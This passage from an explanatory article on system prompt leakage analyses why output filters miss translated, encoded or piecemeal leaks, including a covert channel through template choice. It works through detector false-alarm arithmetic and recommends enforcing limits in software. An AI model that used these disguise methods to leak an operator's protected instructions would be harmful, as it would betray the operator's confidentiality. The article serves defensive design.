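The first premise holds for leaks, because a translated or encoded copy still reveals the prompt. The second was doubtful in 2023, when models made many mistakes with complicated transformations. It is more likely to hold now, particularly for agents that can run code. An operator can make it less likely to hold by not giving a customer-service bot a code tool it doesn't need.

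The third premise still holds when the operator knows the secret, because the operator can prepare translations and decode common formats but can't test every possible disguise. Checking the user's messages helps more, because they normally contain the request for a disguise. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof about single answers doesn't cover filters that check both sides of the conversation. Such a filter can still fail if the user also disguises the request or collects the secret in pieces.

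Operators can also restrict what the bot may say. The 2023 paper describes a system that chooses from a list of approved templates and fills in details such as names and dates. An encrypted secret is extremely unlikely to match a template, but the choice of template can itself carry information. The refund rule has 70 characters, or 560 bits at eight bits each. One choice from 40 fixed replies carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, so in theory a series of 106 replies could convey the whole rule. Restricting the questions to a fixed list as well would prevent this, but the bot would then be little more than a menu of set questions and answers.

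Generating an answer without the secret, as PromptKeeper does with its dummy prompt, gives a much stronger guarantee. But PromptKeeper does this only for answers it flags as suspicious, so a disguised leak can still get through. Jiang and colleagues note that perfect privacy would mean never giving the model the system prompt, which would also make the prompt useless.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a related result about harmful content. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts and outputs can require an infeasible amount of computation, and more flexible filters face similar barriers. A company can't easily remove harmful knowledge from a trained model, but it can delete a refund limit from a system prompt. None of these proofs rules out protecting secrets that the model doesn't need by removing them from the prompt.

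### A million answers a day

A detector can be useful even if it misses some leaks, but false alarms limit how strictly an operator can set it. Suppose a service sends 1,000,000 answers a day, of which 100 are leaks, and its detector has a recall of 0.95. The table compares two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks flagged | 95 | 95 |
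| Leaks missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Total flags | 10,094 | 195 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 49% |
| Time to review every flag, at one minute each | 168 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real leak. Reviewing each day's flags would take 21 people eight hours each, and automatic blocking would stop about 10,000 legitimate answers a day. At a rate of 0.01%, about half the flags are real leaks, and one person can review them all in a morning.

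Most of the published rates are much closer to the first column. At the rates Dong and colleagues measured, their LLM judge (4.9%) would raise about 49,000 false alarms a day and their probe (2.3%) about 23,000. The harmless answers in those tests may differ from ordinary traffic, so an operator's rate could be higher or lower.

Showing that a detector's false alarm rate is as low as 0.01% also takes a large test. An operator would have to test about 30,000 harmless answers without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, by the same calculation as for LAN's 120 harmless answers.

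### A cheap check before a costly one

Two imperfect checks in a row can have a very low false positive rate. Suppose a fast first check catches 98% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. An LLM judge then reads only the flagged answers, catching 97% of the leaks among them and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the harmless ones.

- The first check passes 98 leaks and 19,998 harmless answers to the judge.
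- The judge flags 95 of the leaks and 100 of the harmless answers.

The combined recall is 0.98 × 0.97, or 0.95, and the combined false positive rate is 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.01%. The judge reads about 20,100 answers instead of a million, so 98% of users don't have to wait for it. If each reading costs a tenth of a cent, the daily bill drops from $1,000 to about $20.

These rates are invented, and the judge's 0.5% false-alarm rate is optimistic. The harmless answers that reach the judge are those that most resemble the secret, so they are harder to classify than average. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of them, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day and precision would fall to 9%. The operator should therefore measure the judge's error rate on answers that the first check has flagged.

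The judge also can't recover a leak that the first check misses. With ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.4 as the first check, combined recall on Dong and colleagues' translated and encoded leaks could be at most 65.9%, even with a perfect judge. The first check therefore needs to flag even weak matches and cover different kinds of rewording.

The better detector in the table still misses five leaks a day. Even one missed leak is too many when the secret, such as a password, does lasting damage once anyone publishes it.

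### Keeping the secret out of the prompt

An operator can avoid some of these problems by not giving the model the secret. OWASP's 2025 entry on system prompt leakage describes a bank chatbot whose instructions limit transactions to $5,000 a day and a customer's total loans to $10,000. OWASP warns that someone who learns these limits could get around them. That is possible only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce them, so OWASP recommends enforcing such limits in separate software whose decisions are predictable and easy to audit.

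The shop could do the same with its refund rule. The bot would send each request to a payment program, which would not pay more than 50 dollars without a manager's approval. A customer could still discover the limit by asking for different amounts, but could not get a larger refund by knowing it or by persuading the bot to ignore its instructions.

The edition OWASP (2026) released in August extends this advice. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and also covers policy documents fetched while the model works and descriptions of its tools. Developers should assume that users can discover all of this material. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the earlier advice about passwords and access control now applies to all of it.

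Some operators go further and make their prompts public, as Anthropic has done with Claude's. Hui and colleagues found that 45% of 7,165 applications on Poe did not keep their system prompts confidential. A public prompt needs no leak detector, so it produces no false alarms. But publishing a prompt makes the application easier to copy, and Invicti points out that knowing a bot's instructions helps people design more precise attacks on it.

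| Protected content | Can the operator keep it out of the model's context? | What can users still learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | Yes, by storing them in the software that uses them | Nothing about them from the model |
| Spending limits and permissions | Yes, by enforcing them in software | The limits, by trying different requests |
| The bot's role and tone | No, but the operator can publish them | Nearly everything, from normal use |
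| Working methods and skill files | Only the steps that other software can carry out | Parts of the method, from the results |
| Supplied documents | Yes, for users who have no right to see them | Whatever the answers to permitted users reveal |
| Training data | Only by removing it before training | Passages that the model memorised |

Working methods are the hardest secrets to keep out of a prompt. A company could put a private earnings formula in a separate program and give the model only the result, although a user who knew the inputs might still work out the formula. It can't do this with instructions for interviewing a patient or reviewing a contract, because the model has to follow them itself. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov advise companies not to rely on secret prompts to prevent copying, but a company whose product consists mainly of such instructions may have few other protections.
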